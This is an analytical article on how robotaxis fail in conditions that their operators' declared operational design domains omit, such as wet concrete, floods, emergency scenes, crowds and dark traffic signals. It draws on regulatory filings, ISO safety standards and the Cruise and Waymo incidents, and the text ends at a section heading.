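# Robotaxi failures in conditions their operators never listed

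## What operators declare about where and when their cars can drive

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi that passengers hail through an app. Its automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, steers, brakes and watches the road for the whole trip. SAE International, the engineering society whose standard J3016 supplies most of the field's vocabulary, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means the system needs no human driver in reserve but works only within limits its maker has set. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the biggest American service. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a January filing with California's utilities regulator, reports more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas.

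Operators declare to regulators where and when their cars can drive. These declarations leave out some conditions that the cars meet on the street, such as freshly poured concrete, floodwater, a fire scene, a street party or a junction whose traffic lights have gone dark. When a car fails in one of these conditions, the cause may be a gap in its specification, a misinterpretation of the scene, or a bad choice despite a correct interpretation. Telling these causes apart starts with knowing what the operator had declared.

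### How the car drives and how it stops

The car repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data about the surroundings. Interpretation software uses the data to identify and locate what is in the street, such as cyclists, cones and road surface. Waymo's cars also use detailed 3D maps. Prediction software then estimates where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds, and a planner picks a path and speed that avoid collisions, obey traffic law and get the passenger closer to the destination. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so if the interpretation software labels a patch of wet concrete as ordinary road, nothing in the later stages would cause the planner to steer around it.

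The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a draft revision of the state's definitions for driverless cars, defines a fallback as the response to a system failure or to leaving the conditions the car was designed for. The fallback ends in a *minimal risk condition*. The older California definition described this as a low-risk condition for a car whose system had failed or whose human driver had not responded to a request to take over. The draft describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" for a trip that "cannot or should not be continued", which also covers a working car outside its design conditions. Waymo's cars choose where to stop by the same method they use for ordinary drop-offs, based on open kerb space, other road users and the type of road. A stopped car can still be a hazard, for example by blocking a lane that a fire engine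 needs.

Instead of ending the trip, the car can request *remote assistance*. California defines a remote assistant as a person at another location who gives the car information, advice or a revised goal while the car's own software keeps driving. Someone who steers and brakes from a distance is a remote driver and needs the proper class of driving licence. Waymo uses remote assistants, who look at the car's camera feeds and can, for example, help it around an obstruction or through a multi-point turn. The one exception is that Waymo's Event Response agents can move a car themselves, at very low speed over a very short distance, for instance from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.

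*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) attributes robotaxi firms' preference for remote assistance to its simplicity. The human's answer replaces what the perception software would have supplied, and the rest of the system runs as before. Hans and Walter argue, however, that this kind of help works only from a standstill, so the car must first stop and may hold up traffic while it waits. Their preference for remote driving should carry somewhat less weight in a city, because Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the paper's worked example is a motorway truck. Waymo says that answers arrive within seconds and that for most requests the car can carry on by itself. The two accounts are compatible, because the problem arises in the minority of requests where the car has to wait for a person.

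### The operational design domain

A Level 4 system is limited to its *operational design domain*, or ODD, the operating conditions for which its makers specifically designed it. Under California's revised definition, which follows J3016 almost word for word, these conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

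That last phrase is new to California. The older definition, which Waymo still quoted in its January filing, listed area, road type, speed range, weather and daylight, and ended with "other domain constraints". The newer wording can include dependencies that few people would think to list. If a car can cross a junction only when the traffic lights work, working traffic lights are part of its ODD, even if nobody has written that down. The *declared conditions* are the part of the ODD that an operator has written down for a regulator or the public, and they can be much shorter than the full ODD.

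The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives people who write ODDs three common categories. Scenery covers what stays put during a drive, such as road types, lanes, junctions, signs and roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, smoke, dust and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the moving objects, mainly other traffic.

PEGASUS, a research project, divided the same material more finely, into six layers. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists them as road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary modifications, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. The awkward cases all fit into these layers. Wet concrete and a police cordon are temporary modifications, fire engines and crowds are moving objects, floodwater is an environmental condition, and a dead traffic light is road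 furniture that isn't working. Someone writing a declaration who went through the layers one at a time would have a fair chance of thinking of each case. Hans and Walter identify temporary modifications and moving objects as the layers where automated systems are most limited, because such events are hard to predict.

No list covers everything, though, so anyone reading an ODD also needs a default rule for whatever it leaves out. Under a *restrictive* reading, anything the text does not mention lies outside the domain. Under a *permissive* reading, anything the text does not exclude lies inside. Suppose an operator declares this:

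- Roads: city streets with speed limits up to 35 mph.
- Weather: dry, or light rain.
- Hours: 6 a.m. to midnight.

A burst water main could leave a foot of water across both lanes of a 25 mph street at noon on a dry day. The road, weather and hour would all match the declared domain, but the three lines don't mention standing water. On the restrictive reading, the street is outside the domain, and a car that drives in has broken its declared limits even if it gets through. The permissive reading puts the street inside the domain, so the car may enter, and if it stalls in the water, the operator has failed at something it claimed the car could do.

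If the three lines are read literally as prohibiting every condition they don't list, almost every street is out of bounds, because they also omit things like sofas in the gutter and people in costumes. If unlisted conditions are allowed, the car has to handle every oddity that the author didn't foresee. Both readings also depend on detection, so a ban on entering floods doesn't help if the car's software mistakes a flood for a wet road.

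Shinde and colleagues, who work at the truck-automation company Torc, chiefly complain that even a detailed operational design domain (ODD) describes where a system may operate without prescribing what it must demonstrably do there. They propose a catalogue of 21 behaviours, from which engineers would build testable *competencies* by adding a context and a pass mark. For example, the behaviour of changing lanes becomes a competency when it is specified as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds, measured against set thresholds.

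The catalogue is presented as an illustration, with no claim that it is complete. Its eight urban behaviours include obeying traffic signals and stop signs, but none covers a junction with dead signals, and the response to emergency vehicles appears only under highways.

### What California makes an applicant write down

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues permits for carrying passengers in them. The DMV announced a comprehensive rewrite of its rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rewrite does not change the CPUC's separate robotaxi requirements, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

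California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to put driverless cars into service to identify their operational design domain (ODD) and certify that they are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" it. The company must also identify "commonly-occurring or restricted conditions" in which the cars cannot drive themselves, or cannot do so reliably, including bad weather, traffic, roadway characteristics and "other known domain constraints". If the cars have no such built-in block, the company may instead state how the system disengages safely. It must also describe how the system reacts when a car is outside its ODD or meets a listed condition, for example by reaching a minimal risk condition or moving a safe distance from the active lanes.

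California's DMV already required applicants for its early deployment permits to identify the operational design domain (ODD) and to describe commonly occurring restricted conditions.

The definition of the ODD does not settle whether unlisted conditions fall inside or outside it, and the application duties point in different directions. The applicant must certify that the car cannot drive itself outside the domain, which suggests that unlisted conditions are excluded. Read strictly, this would require the car to notice every unlisted thing on the street. But the applicant must also list what the car cannot handle, which suggests that everything else is included. The qualifiers "commonly occurring" and "known" narrow that list. An applicant can honestly leave out fresh concrete across a traffic lane, because it is uncommon, and any constraint that nobody at the company has thought of.

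The same article also requires the company to certify that it designed the system to detect and respond to roadway situations in compliance with the California Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except where safety requires otherwise. Traffic law includes rules for dead signals, police directions and closed roads. So when a declared ODD omits a condition such as dark signals, a written requirement can still govern what the car should do, and the omission alone does not show a gap in the specification.

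The DMV also requires an applicant for an ordinary passenger vehicle to have tested it for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD, and to describe its *safety case*, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department explains that it wants a description of how the evidence supports the argument, not all of the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. The department can ask for more, but it starts from a summary, which is summarized again for the public.

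### What the published texts contain

The CPUC's permit list, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, shows that the commission posts ODDs only for companies with driverless deployment permits. The DMV approved Waymo's latest ODD statement, which is attached to the January filing, on 21 November 2025. The statement is about two pages long, plus maps.

In its statement, Waymo says its cars can drive on all types of road accessible for ride-hailing and deliveries, from freeways to driveways, at all speed limits and at any hour. It includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and excludes only widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway. Apart from the map, the statement had not changed since March 2025.

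Waymo's filing also has a section on "dynamic operating parameters", which probably matters more than the weather row. Waymo reserves the right to tighten the limits for some or all of its cars at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. It has designed its cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if they meet conditions outside the limits in force. On a stormy night, those limits may be much narrower than the declared ones, and nobody outside the company can tell from the filing what they are.

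This is permissive drafting. A flooded street is a city street, and if the water counts as weather it falls under "other conditions"; nothing in the text takes it out again. Other companies have written theirs differently. A version of the DMV's public table dated March 2024, in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, has Mercedes-Benz limited to freeways and highways in daytime at 40 mph, with flooded highways, heavy smoke, heavy dust, heavy fog and snowstorms excluded. At least one manufacturer, then, thought of floods and wrote them down. The exclusion cost it less than it would cost Waymo, because the Mercedes system is a feature of private cars with a driver in the seat who can take over. Nuro, a company with a background in delivery vehicles, went the other way and listed what its vehicles *can* do, including dry or wet pavement and light rain. ("Wet pavement"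 there is rain on a hard surface, which has nothing to do with wet concrete.)

The utilities commission now lists the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, as suspended. According to techyes' *Cruise waymo california dmv autonomous vehicle permit*, which appears to be a repost of a news report from the time, the DMV approved Cruise's cars in 2021 to drive from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at up to 30 mph, including in light rain and fog. The reported terms don't mention any of the five conditions at issue.

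A Cruise spokesperson told The Robot Report that the hours restricted only paid driverless rides for the public, and that the company could test around the clock, with or without a driver. A Cruise car on the street at noon was not necessarily breaking any rule. These terms come from the first permit and may not have applied in later years.

The table compares the five conditions with the fuller texts. The middle column covers the chapter on adverse events in Waymo's passenger safety plan. The utilities commission requires this plan, and Waymo attached it to the same January filing.

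| Condition | Waymo: declared ODD | Waymo: safety plan, adverse events | Mercedes-Benz entry, California DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet concrete | Absent | Absent, though road closures for construction are named | Absent |
| Floods | Absent | Absent, though "natural disasters" are named | Excluded (flooded highways) |
| Emergency scenes | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Crowds | Absent | Named | Absent |
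| Dark signals | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The second column shows that Waymo had considered the conditions in the first. According to its plan, the cars can detect emergency scenes from a distance, early enough to manoeuvre away, with a multi-point turn if necessary. They can also detect crowds gathered in the roadway or crossing it. When one car meets an unplanned road closure, Waymo can quickly route the rest of the fleet around it. The company reduces the number of cars near known events such as parades, and has arrangements with some public safety agencies to be told quickly which areas to avoid.

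Neither of Waymo's columns lists dark signals, though the company had designed for them too. On 30 January 2026, two days after the date on that filing, Waymo (2026) told the utilities commission that its cars treat a darkened traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases the car also requests confirmation from remote assistance and waits for it before proceeding.

Waymo had therefore foreseen three of the five conditions and built something for them, though its declared ODD mentions none of them. This does not show that the designs worked on the street. These texts describe no comparable design for wet concrete or floodwater. However, a two-page public statement is far shorter than the specification a company's engineers work from, which may contain pages on standing water, so a condition's absence from the statement is only weak evidence that the specification omits it. A public exclusion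 is better evidence of what a company considered. Mercedes-Benz publicly excluded floods, so somebody there had certainly thought about them.

More disclosure would help only if it covered the right documents. The utilities commission already requires companies in its deployment programme to make their ODDs public. In January 2026 it asked whether to extend that requirement to companies in its pilot programme and to later changes in an ODD. Waymo opposed both extensions. It argued that the DMV already keeps a description of each company's ODD on its website, and that companies should be free to notify the commission's staff voluntarily when they expand into new areas. Waymo also opposed requiring a new 30-day attestation after ODD changes that materially affect the safety plan, arguing that the commission had created the requirement to give new fleets some experience on California roads before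 they carried passengers.

Waymo has a point about duplication, because an outsider would learn very little from a second copy of a text like its own about what happens when one of its cars reaches a flooded underpass. Documents setting out the required behaviours underneath the ODD and the operating parameters in force on a given night would be useful, but the commission did not ask for either.

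## Missing specification, misperception and wrong decision

When a robotaxi drives into floodwater, it may have had no rule about standing water, its software may have mistaken the water for wet road, or the software may have recognised the water and driven in anyway. A bystander couldn't tell these failures apart, but each needs a different repair: a new rule, a better detector, or a change in how the planner selects actions.

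### Failures in which nothing is broken

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers cars that behave dangerously although every part works as built. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults and is based on the assumption that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. ISO 21448 is not based on that assumption. It applies to driving automation levels 1 to 5, and to remote assistance that can affect the car's decisions and lead to a hazard. ISO began studying a working draft of the next edition on 3 July 2026, so some definitions may change.

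The central term is *functional insufficiency*, which the US vehicle-safety regulator also used in July 2026. ISO divides functional insufficiencies into two types. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In one of the standard's examples, a car cannot properly process an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the equipment can do, such as a sensor's range or a classifier's accuracy.

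An insufficiency can remain in a car for years without causing harm. It takes effect only when a *triggering condition*, a feature of the scene, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system's poor accuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made that sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition. Fresh concrete and dead traffic lights are also triggering conditions, and they expose weaknesses the car already had.

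Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) show in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the SOTIF standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although "hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" all depend on it. The standard's diagrams explain hazardous behaviour using those same terms, so the definitions are circular. Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm instead. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and the other definitions follow. They add that omissions, such as failing to slow down, count as behaviour.

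Starting from harm avoids the circularity, but the standard counts only injury to people as harm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash may delay a fire engine, a kind of loss that current safety terms were not mainly written to cover. A usable definition of robotaxi failure therefore has to include obstruction.

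ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios by testing the known ones directly and exploring on the road and in simulation to find the unknown ones.

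ISO notes that both kinds of insufficiency can be known or unknown, so "unknown" does not mean "missing from the specification". A company may know that its detector struggles with dark holes in dark asphalt. Waymo had designed for darkened traffic lights without declaring them. The grid records what the developers know about a scenario, but not which part of the car would fail in it.

### A notation for the failures

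Some notation makes the differences exact. Let *w* be the state of the world around the car, and *D* the set of world states that the operator has declared its cars can handle. Let *S(w)* be the set of actions that the written requirements allow in *w*. The car never has direct access to *w*. It has a perceived state, *p(w)*, and uses that to choose an action, *a(p(w))*.

*S(w)* draws on every written requirement that binds the car, including the traffic law the company has certified its system to follow. ISO also uses a broad definition, which includes requirements that engineers derive during later analysis, even if their company doesn't call them "the specification".

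The perceived state never matches the world completely. ISO describes it as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". It only needs to be *adequate*, meaning that it calls for the same behaviour as the true state: *S(p(w)) = S(w)*. The perceived state is still adequate if the software takes a dark blue lorry for a black one, but not if it takes a flood for a wet road.

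| Failure | In the notation |
|---|---|
| Specification gap: the condition is missing from the vocabulary | *S(w)* is blank, because the specification has no term for what makes *w* unusual |
| Specification gap: the condition is listed without a required behaviour | *w* is in *D*, but *S(w)* is blank |
| Perception failure | *S(w)* exists, *S(p(w))* differs from it, and *a(p(w))* is not in *S(w)* |
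| Decision failure | *S(w)* exists, *S(p(w))* equals it, and *a(p(w))* is still not in *S(w)* |

A vocabulary gap is easiest to see where engineers have written *D* very precisely. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car. It gives each condition a unit and numerical limits, so that light rain means less than 0.25 cm an hour and the densest fog means visibility below 60 metres. Software can then check the current values as the car drives. The tabulated limits cover lighting, rain, fog, snow and the car's own speed. A hole in the road would change none of these values, so a car that relied on them alone would treat the street as normal. To close such a gap, engineers must first add a term for the missing condition and a way to detect it, and then write a rule for it.

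A missing behaviour is easier to fix. Suppose a specification lists roadworks as part of the domain, and the software recognises a worker directing traffic by hand, but nobody has written down whether the car should follow the worker's wave into the oncoming lane. Because the software already recognises the situation, one added rule might be enough. Shinde and colleagues want their catalogue of behaviours to fill this gap.

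A specification can also contain a wrong rule. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of a specification that sets an inadequate level of braking for a given scenario. ISO also counts this as an insufficiency of specification, although no rule is missing and the car is dangerous because it follows the one it has.

An operator may exclude floods from a car's domain, and the car may then meet one and mistake it for a wet road. In the notation, *w* lies outside *D* while *p(w)* lies inside it. The operator can truthfully say that the car was outside its domain. But both the exclusion and the required response, which was to stay out or reach a minimal risk condition, were in writing. The car failed to recognize the condition that should have triggered that response, so this is a perception failure.

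Koopman and Widen think the definition of safety should cover such cases. A human pilot is supposed to judge when the weather is too bad to fly, but a driverless car has nobody on board to make that judgement, so by default it has to enforce its own limits. It also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly pushes it outside them. Both are difficult. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with people who work on these systems, and the challenges they described include detecting the ODD and detecting that the car has left it. Each condition an operator excludes is therefore another one the perception software has to recognise.

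Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that ISO's terms apply both to the whole vehicle and to its elements, so the same event can get two labels. If engineers specify a detector whose range is too short for the car's ODD, the detector has an insufficient specification, but the vehicle had a good rule about braking for obstacles and didn't perceive its surroundings well enough to apply it. Consistent labels require judging events at one level, and the vehicle is the sensible level for a question about what operators wrote down. They also note that a detector that misses an obstacle in a single frame does no harm if the car can brake harder a moment later, but if it keeps missing the obstacle as the car approaches, the car will hit it. *p(w)* therefore has to describe several seconds of driving.

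They also note that perception and planning are judged by different standards. Investigators can compare what the software perceived with what was really there, but planning has no ground truth, only a desired policy. In the notation, a decision failure can therefore occur only where somebody has written *S(w)*. A car with no applicable rule may do something foolish, but calling that a wrong decision means adding the rule afterwards.

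### The repair test

Often more than one element falls short at once, and the definitions alone do not settle which to blame. A *repair test* helps. Fix one element, leave the others as they were, and ask whether the car would still have failed. For this to work, each repair has to be limited:

- **Specification:** engineers write the missing or better rule, and the planner follows it whenever the car's existing perception reports the relevant condition.
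- **Perception:** the planner receives an accurate picture, but keeps its existing rules.
- **Decision:** the planner picks the best action that its existing rules allow, given the picture it had.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) examines, on paper, a planner that computes a car's path and speed. It assumes that every 50 milliseconds the planner receives a fully accurate map and a complete list of nearby moving objects and obstacles, with reliable predictions for the next six seconds. If the planner still produces a dangerous path, bad perception cannot be the cause. This method isolates weaknesses in planning, but it can't show how often they matter in a car whose inputs are imperfect.

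A hypothetical case illustrates the possible results of the test. A water company digs a trench across one lane of a 25 mph street and covers it with a steel plate. Someone takes the plate overnight, and early the next morning a robotaxi drops a front wheel into the trench.

Suppose first that the specification told the car to stop before open trenches, but the software labelled this one as new asphalt. This is a perception failure, because correcting the label would have been enough for the planner to apply the rule and stop. A better rule or planner would not have helped, since new asphalt gives the car no reason to stop. If the software had identified the trench correctly and the planner had driven on anyway, the failure would have been a wrong decision by the same test.

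Now suppose the software reported a possible hole with 40% confidence. The specification required a stop only at 50% or more. It also required the planner to move away from a doubtful surface whenever the next lane was free. The next lane was free, but the planner gave too much weight to saving time and kept the car in its lane. Engineers could have kept the wheel out of the hole by lowering the threshold to 30%, improving the sensing until it reported 90% confidence, or correcting the planner so that it changed lanes. Any one of these repairs would have been enough, so the failure has no single cause, and a company can choose the least embarrassing explanation without saying anything false.

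In the last version, nobody at the company had thought about open trenches. The specification doesn't mention them, its rules cover only things that stand above the road surface, and the perception software reports the trench as a shadow. The company has to fix both the rules and the perception. If it only added a rule about trenches, the rule would never apply, because perception wouldn't report one. If it only fixed perception, the planner would receive the exact shape of the hole but have no rule requiring it to stop.

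ISO also distinguishes a *single-point* functional insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour directly, from a *multiple-point* one, which does so only in conjunction with insufficiencies in other elements. These terms describe causes, and a failure with multiple-point causes may need only one repair. With the 40% report, the car fell in only because the threshold, the sensing and the planner were all inadequate (*A and B and C*), so fixing any one of them prevents the failure. With the shadow, the missing rule and the poor perception are single-point causes, each enough to put the wheel in the hole (*A or B*), so both have to be fixed.

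Putze and colleagues give a less clear-cut example, in which a car follows a truck with ice on its roof. The car can observe the truck's load only to a limited degree, so it doesn't keep extra distance. If the ice falls, the evasive manoeuvre in the car's specification is insufficient. The car therefore has weaknesses in both its sensing and the specification for its planning. Either a longer gap or a better manoeuvre might have prevented an injury, depending on the speed and how the ice fell. Real cases will often depend on details like these, so the test requires a reconstruction of the incident rather than a plausible story.

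*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) deliberately ignores causes when it rates hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. Insufficient braking can kill someone whether it comes from a missing requirement, a weak sensor or a software fault, and for most hazardous behaviours none of these can be ruled out in advance. The cause matters later, when someone has to decide what to fix or whether the failure came from the operator's list of conditions.

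### Are the object classes a specification?

Specification and perception are harder to separate in a learned system. Engineers train a neural network on labelled examples, and the labels come from a list of classes such as car, cyclist and cone. If the list has no class for an open trench, one could say either that perception failed or that the specification was incomplete.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and takes up the suggestion that such tasks may be "inherently unspecifiable". On that view, the training examples have to serve as the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls the training data an implicit specification. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the lack of an explicit specification as an advantage, because it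 makes neural networks suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail. If all this is right, every misperception is also a flaw in the specification, and the two categories are no longer distinct.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification covers every case in a set that may be infinite, while a training set contains only the cases that somebody collected. For example, the rule "stop before any opening that could catch a wheel" applies to a trench that no camera has filmed, but ten thousand pictures of other trenches do not guarantee that this one is covered.

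Engineers can also set requirements for perception without first defining what a pedestrian is. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) suggests requiring the software to classify each new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. A looser version requires the right class in at least four frames out of five. The paper cites the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian but its perception system failed to settle on one class. Anyone with the logs could check a car against the one-second rule, and a breach would be a perception failure in the ordinary sense.

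Safe behaviour is also difficult to define for systems that don't use machine learning. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) separate uncertainty about an open world, which affects any automated car, from uncertainty specific to learned components, such as the large change in a network's output that a slight change in its input can produce. A program written entirely by hand would also have needed some way to represent the trench.

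These replies preserve the distinction in most cases, but not all. When nobody has thought of trenches, the same oversight leaves them out of both the rules and the list of classes. The repair test then gives the joint result, and there is no fact about which of the two really failed.

### Could every failure be called a gap?

Because no specification contains every detail, a critic can always attribute a failure to a gap in the specification by asking for more detail. For example, if the specification required the car to stop before open trenches and the car missed one at dusk, the critic could reply that the specification should have included "at dusk, on dark asphalt, from 40 metres away".

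Two restrictions keep most perception failures from being classed as missing specifications. The first is to judge the specification as it stood on the day and to accept that a general requirement covers the particular cases under it, so a rule about open trenches already covers open trenches at dusk. The second comes from the repair test, which changes the specification while holding perception fixed. Adding "at dusk" to the rule doesn't help a camera see in the dark. If the car would still have ended up in the trench under the longer rule, the missing words did not cause the failure.

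The restrictions work less well against decision failures, because a planner can often follow a more detailed rule as soon as someone writes it. If a planner chose the wrong lane, either a rule naming the correct lane or better judgement under the old rule would have fixed the outcome. The critic has a point here, because engineers choose how much to leave to the planner's judgement, and that choice changes where the border falls between a missing rule and a bad decision.

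Calling a failure a specification gap doesn't excuse it. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. The company tried to portray this as an event nobody could have foreseen. But a specification could cover such a case without anticipating the exact sequence, by requiring the car to locate anyone it has hit before it moves again. If the company had no such requirement, that gap was foreseeable.

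### What outsiders can establish

To run the repair test on a real failure, investigators would need the requirements in force at the time, a record of what the car perceived, the raw sensor data to compare it with, and a record of the options the planner considered. Ideally, they would also replay the scene in simulation, changing one element at a time.

Shinde and colleagues use a classification from SAE's J3237 that sorts measurements of driving performance by how much of the driving system's data they require. *Black-box* measurements need none, *grey-box* ones need data on the system's status, and *white-box* ones need its full internal data. A bystander's video is black-box evidence. It shows roughly what *w* was and what the car did, but it doesn't show *p(w)*. Distinguishing a misperception from a bad decision usually takes white-box data, which the company holds and outsiders seldom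 see.

Recall reports help somewhat, because they describe a repair that the company made. But a repair that works may not be the only one that would have worked, so a recall that changes the perception software doesn't rule out a bad rule or a bad decision. Some recalls don't isolate a defect at all. Koopman and Widen discuss a series of collisions between emergency vehicles and cars with driving automation, which included at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall responded to the pattern of losses and didn't identify a specific, reproducible defect.

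Company accounts are often the only public source on what the software perceived, and the company decides what goes into them. They deserve more weight when they embarrass the company, because an operator has little reason to claim falsely that its car recognised the water and drove in anyway, but an obvious reason to blame a one-off event.

Outsiders can more easily tell whether a requirement existed, at least when one did. If traffic law covers a situation, *S(w)* is not blank, and an outsider can reject the claim of a specification gap without seeing any logs. Proving a gap is much harder, because the rule might be in an unpublished document.

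## Seeing a hazard and acting on it: wet concrete and floodwater

On 15 August 2023, a driverless Cruise car entered a construction area in San Francisco and sank its front wheels into fresh concrete. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded stretch of road, and the water carried it into a creek. Waymo told the federal regulator that its car had detected the water and kept going, but Cruise did not say publicly at the time whether its car had detected anything unusual.

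### The Cruise car on Golden Gate Avenue

The Cruise car, based on the Chevrolet Bolt, had nobody in it. Mihalascu (2023) reported in *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco* that the car went only a short distance before getting stuck on Golden Gate Avenue, between Fillmore and Steiner Streets. Less than a week earlier, the state's utilities commission had voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand their services in the city to 24 hours a day. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi service.

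Cruise confirmed the incident in a reply on X: "One of our AVs drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete." The company said it had recovered the car and was in contact with the city. It did not explain in the reply why the car drove in, and "stopped" could mean either that the software halted the car when the wheels began to sink or that the concrete held it.

The best-known explanation came from Paul Harvey, a local resident who spoke to the news site SFGate and is also quoted in Gizmodo's *Self-Driving Car in San Francisco Gets Stuck in Wet Concrete*. Harvey thought the car treated the concrete as a road because it couldn't detect that the concrete was fresh. He may well have been right, but he was describing what he saw from the street, and a car that had detected the building site and driven in anyway would have looked the same to him.

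Neither Mihalascu nor Gizmodo describes the cones, barriers, signs or workers that would normally mark off a site like this. Those details matter for the diagnosis because cones across the lane would have given the car a reason to stay out before its software had to assess the concrete, but if the closure had a gap, the surface may have been the only warning.

### How a car judges that a surface is drivable

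Robotaxis generally assess the ground ahead by combining a stored map, lidar measurements of its shape, and camera images. Wet concrete is hard to identify from any of these. Companies weight them differently, and Cruise did not explain how its car had used them on Golden Gate Avenue.

The map records where the lanes and kerbs are. Someone surveyed the street before the road crew arrived, so the map still shows an ordinary lane where the crew has dug up the surface and poured a new one. The map won't change until a person or another car reports the roadworks.

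Lidar gives the car a three-dimensional cloud of points. Software fits a ground surface through the lowest points and looks for anything that rises above or drops below it, such as a kerb, a cone or an open trench. But workers level fresh concrete to match the pavement around it, so its points lie flat, at the expected height, between the kerbs. Lidar measures the position of the concrete's surface but not whether it will bear a car's weight.

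A neural network assigns each pixel in the car's camera images to a class such as road, pavement, vehicle or vegetation, a process called *semantic segmentation*. In a common design, the network spreads a total probability of 1 over its list of classes. If the list has no class for wet concrete, most of the probability will probably go to "road", because fresh concrete is a smooth grey area about as wide as a lane. A score of 0.95 for road then means that the patch looks more like road than like anything else on the list, not that the car can drive on it.

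Using several sensors normally helps because they tend to make different errors. Lidar, for example, can detect a dark lorry that a camera misses at night. With wet concrete, the map, lidar and camera can all wrongly indicate that the surface is drivable, because none of them measures firmness. The matching results could even increase the software's confidence in the error.

Floodwater gives sensors more to detect than wet concrete does. Calm water can reflect laser pulses away from the car, leaving a gap in the lidar point cloud, while rough or muddy water may return points from its surface. A camera may pick up ripples, reflections of the sky and lane markings that vanish partway along the road. Depth is harder to judge, because two centimetres of brown water and a metre of it can look much the same from above.

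In principle, a good map can help a car estimate water depth. If the map shows the road at 198.0 metres above sea level and lidar measures the water's surface at 198.4, the water is about 40 centimetres deep, provided the flood hasn't washed away the road underneath. The same subtraction can't distinguish fresh concrete from an intact road, because it gives roughly zero for both. Waymo has not said whether its cars estimate depth this way.

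Engineers can also add an *anomaly detector*, software that scores how badly a patch of the scene fits every known class. In principle it could flag wet concrete even if its training data contained none. Its weakness is false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one stretch of road in a million has a surface that would trap a car, and that the detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging one ordinary stretch in a thousand. Over a billion stretches, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 hazards and raise about a million false alarms, so a car that stopped for every alarm would make more than a thousand needless stops for each useful one.

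If the car has already detected that it is in a construction site, and one stretch in a hundred there is dangerous, the same detector would catch 950 of the 1,000 hazards in 100,000 stretches and raise only 99 false alarms. About 91% of its alarms would then be real. The actual false-alarm rate would be higher, because construction sites are full of steel plates and odd patches, but even at ten times the rate, nearly half the alarms would be real. A mediocre surface detector therefore becomes useful once the car has detected roadworks, so on Golden Gate Avenue, recognising the cones may have mattered more than recognising the wet concrete.

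### Missed roadworks, or a misread surface?

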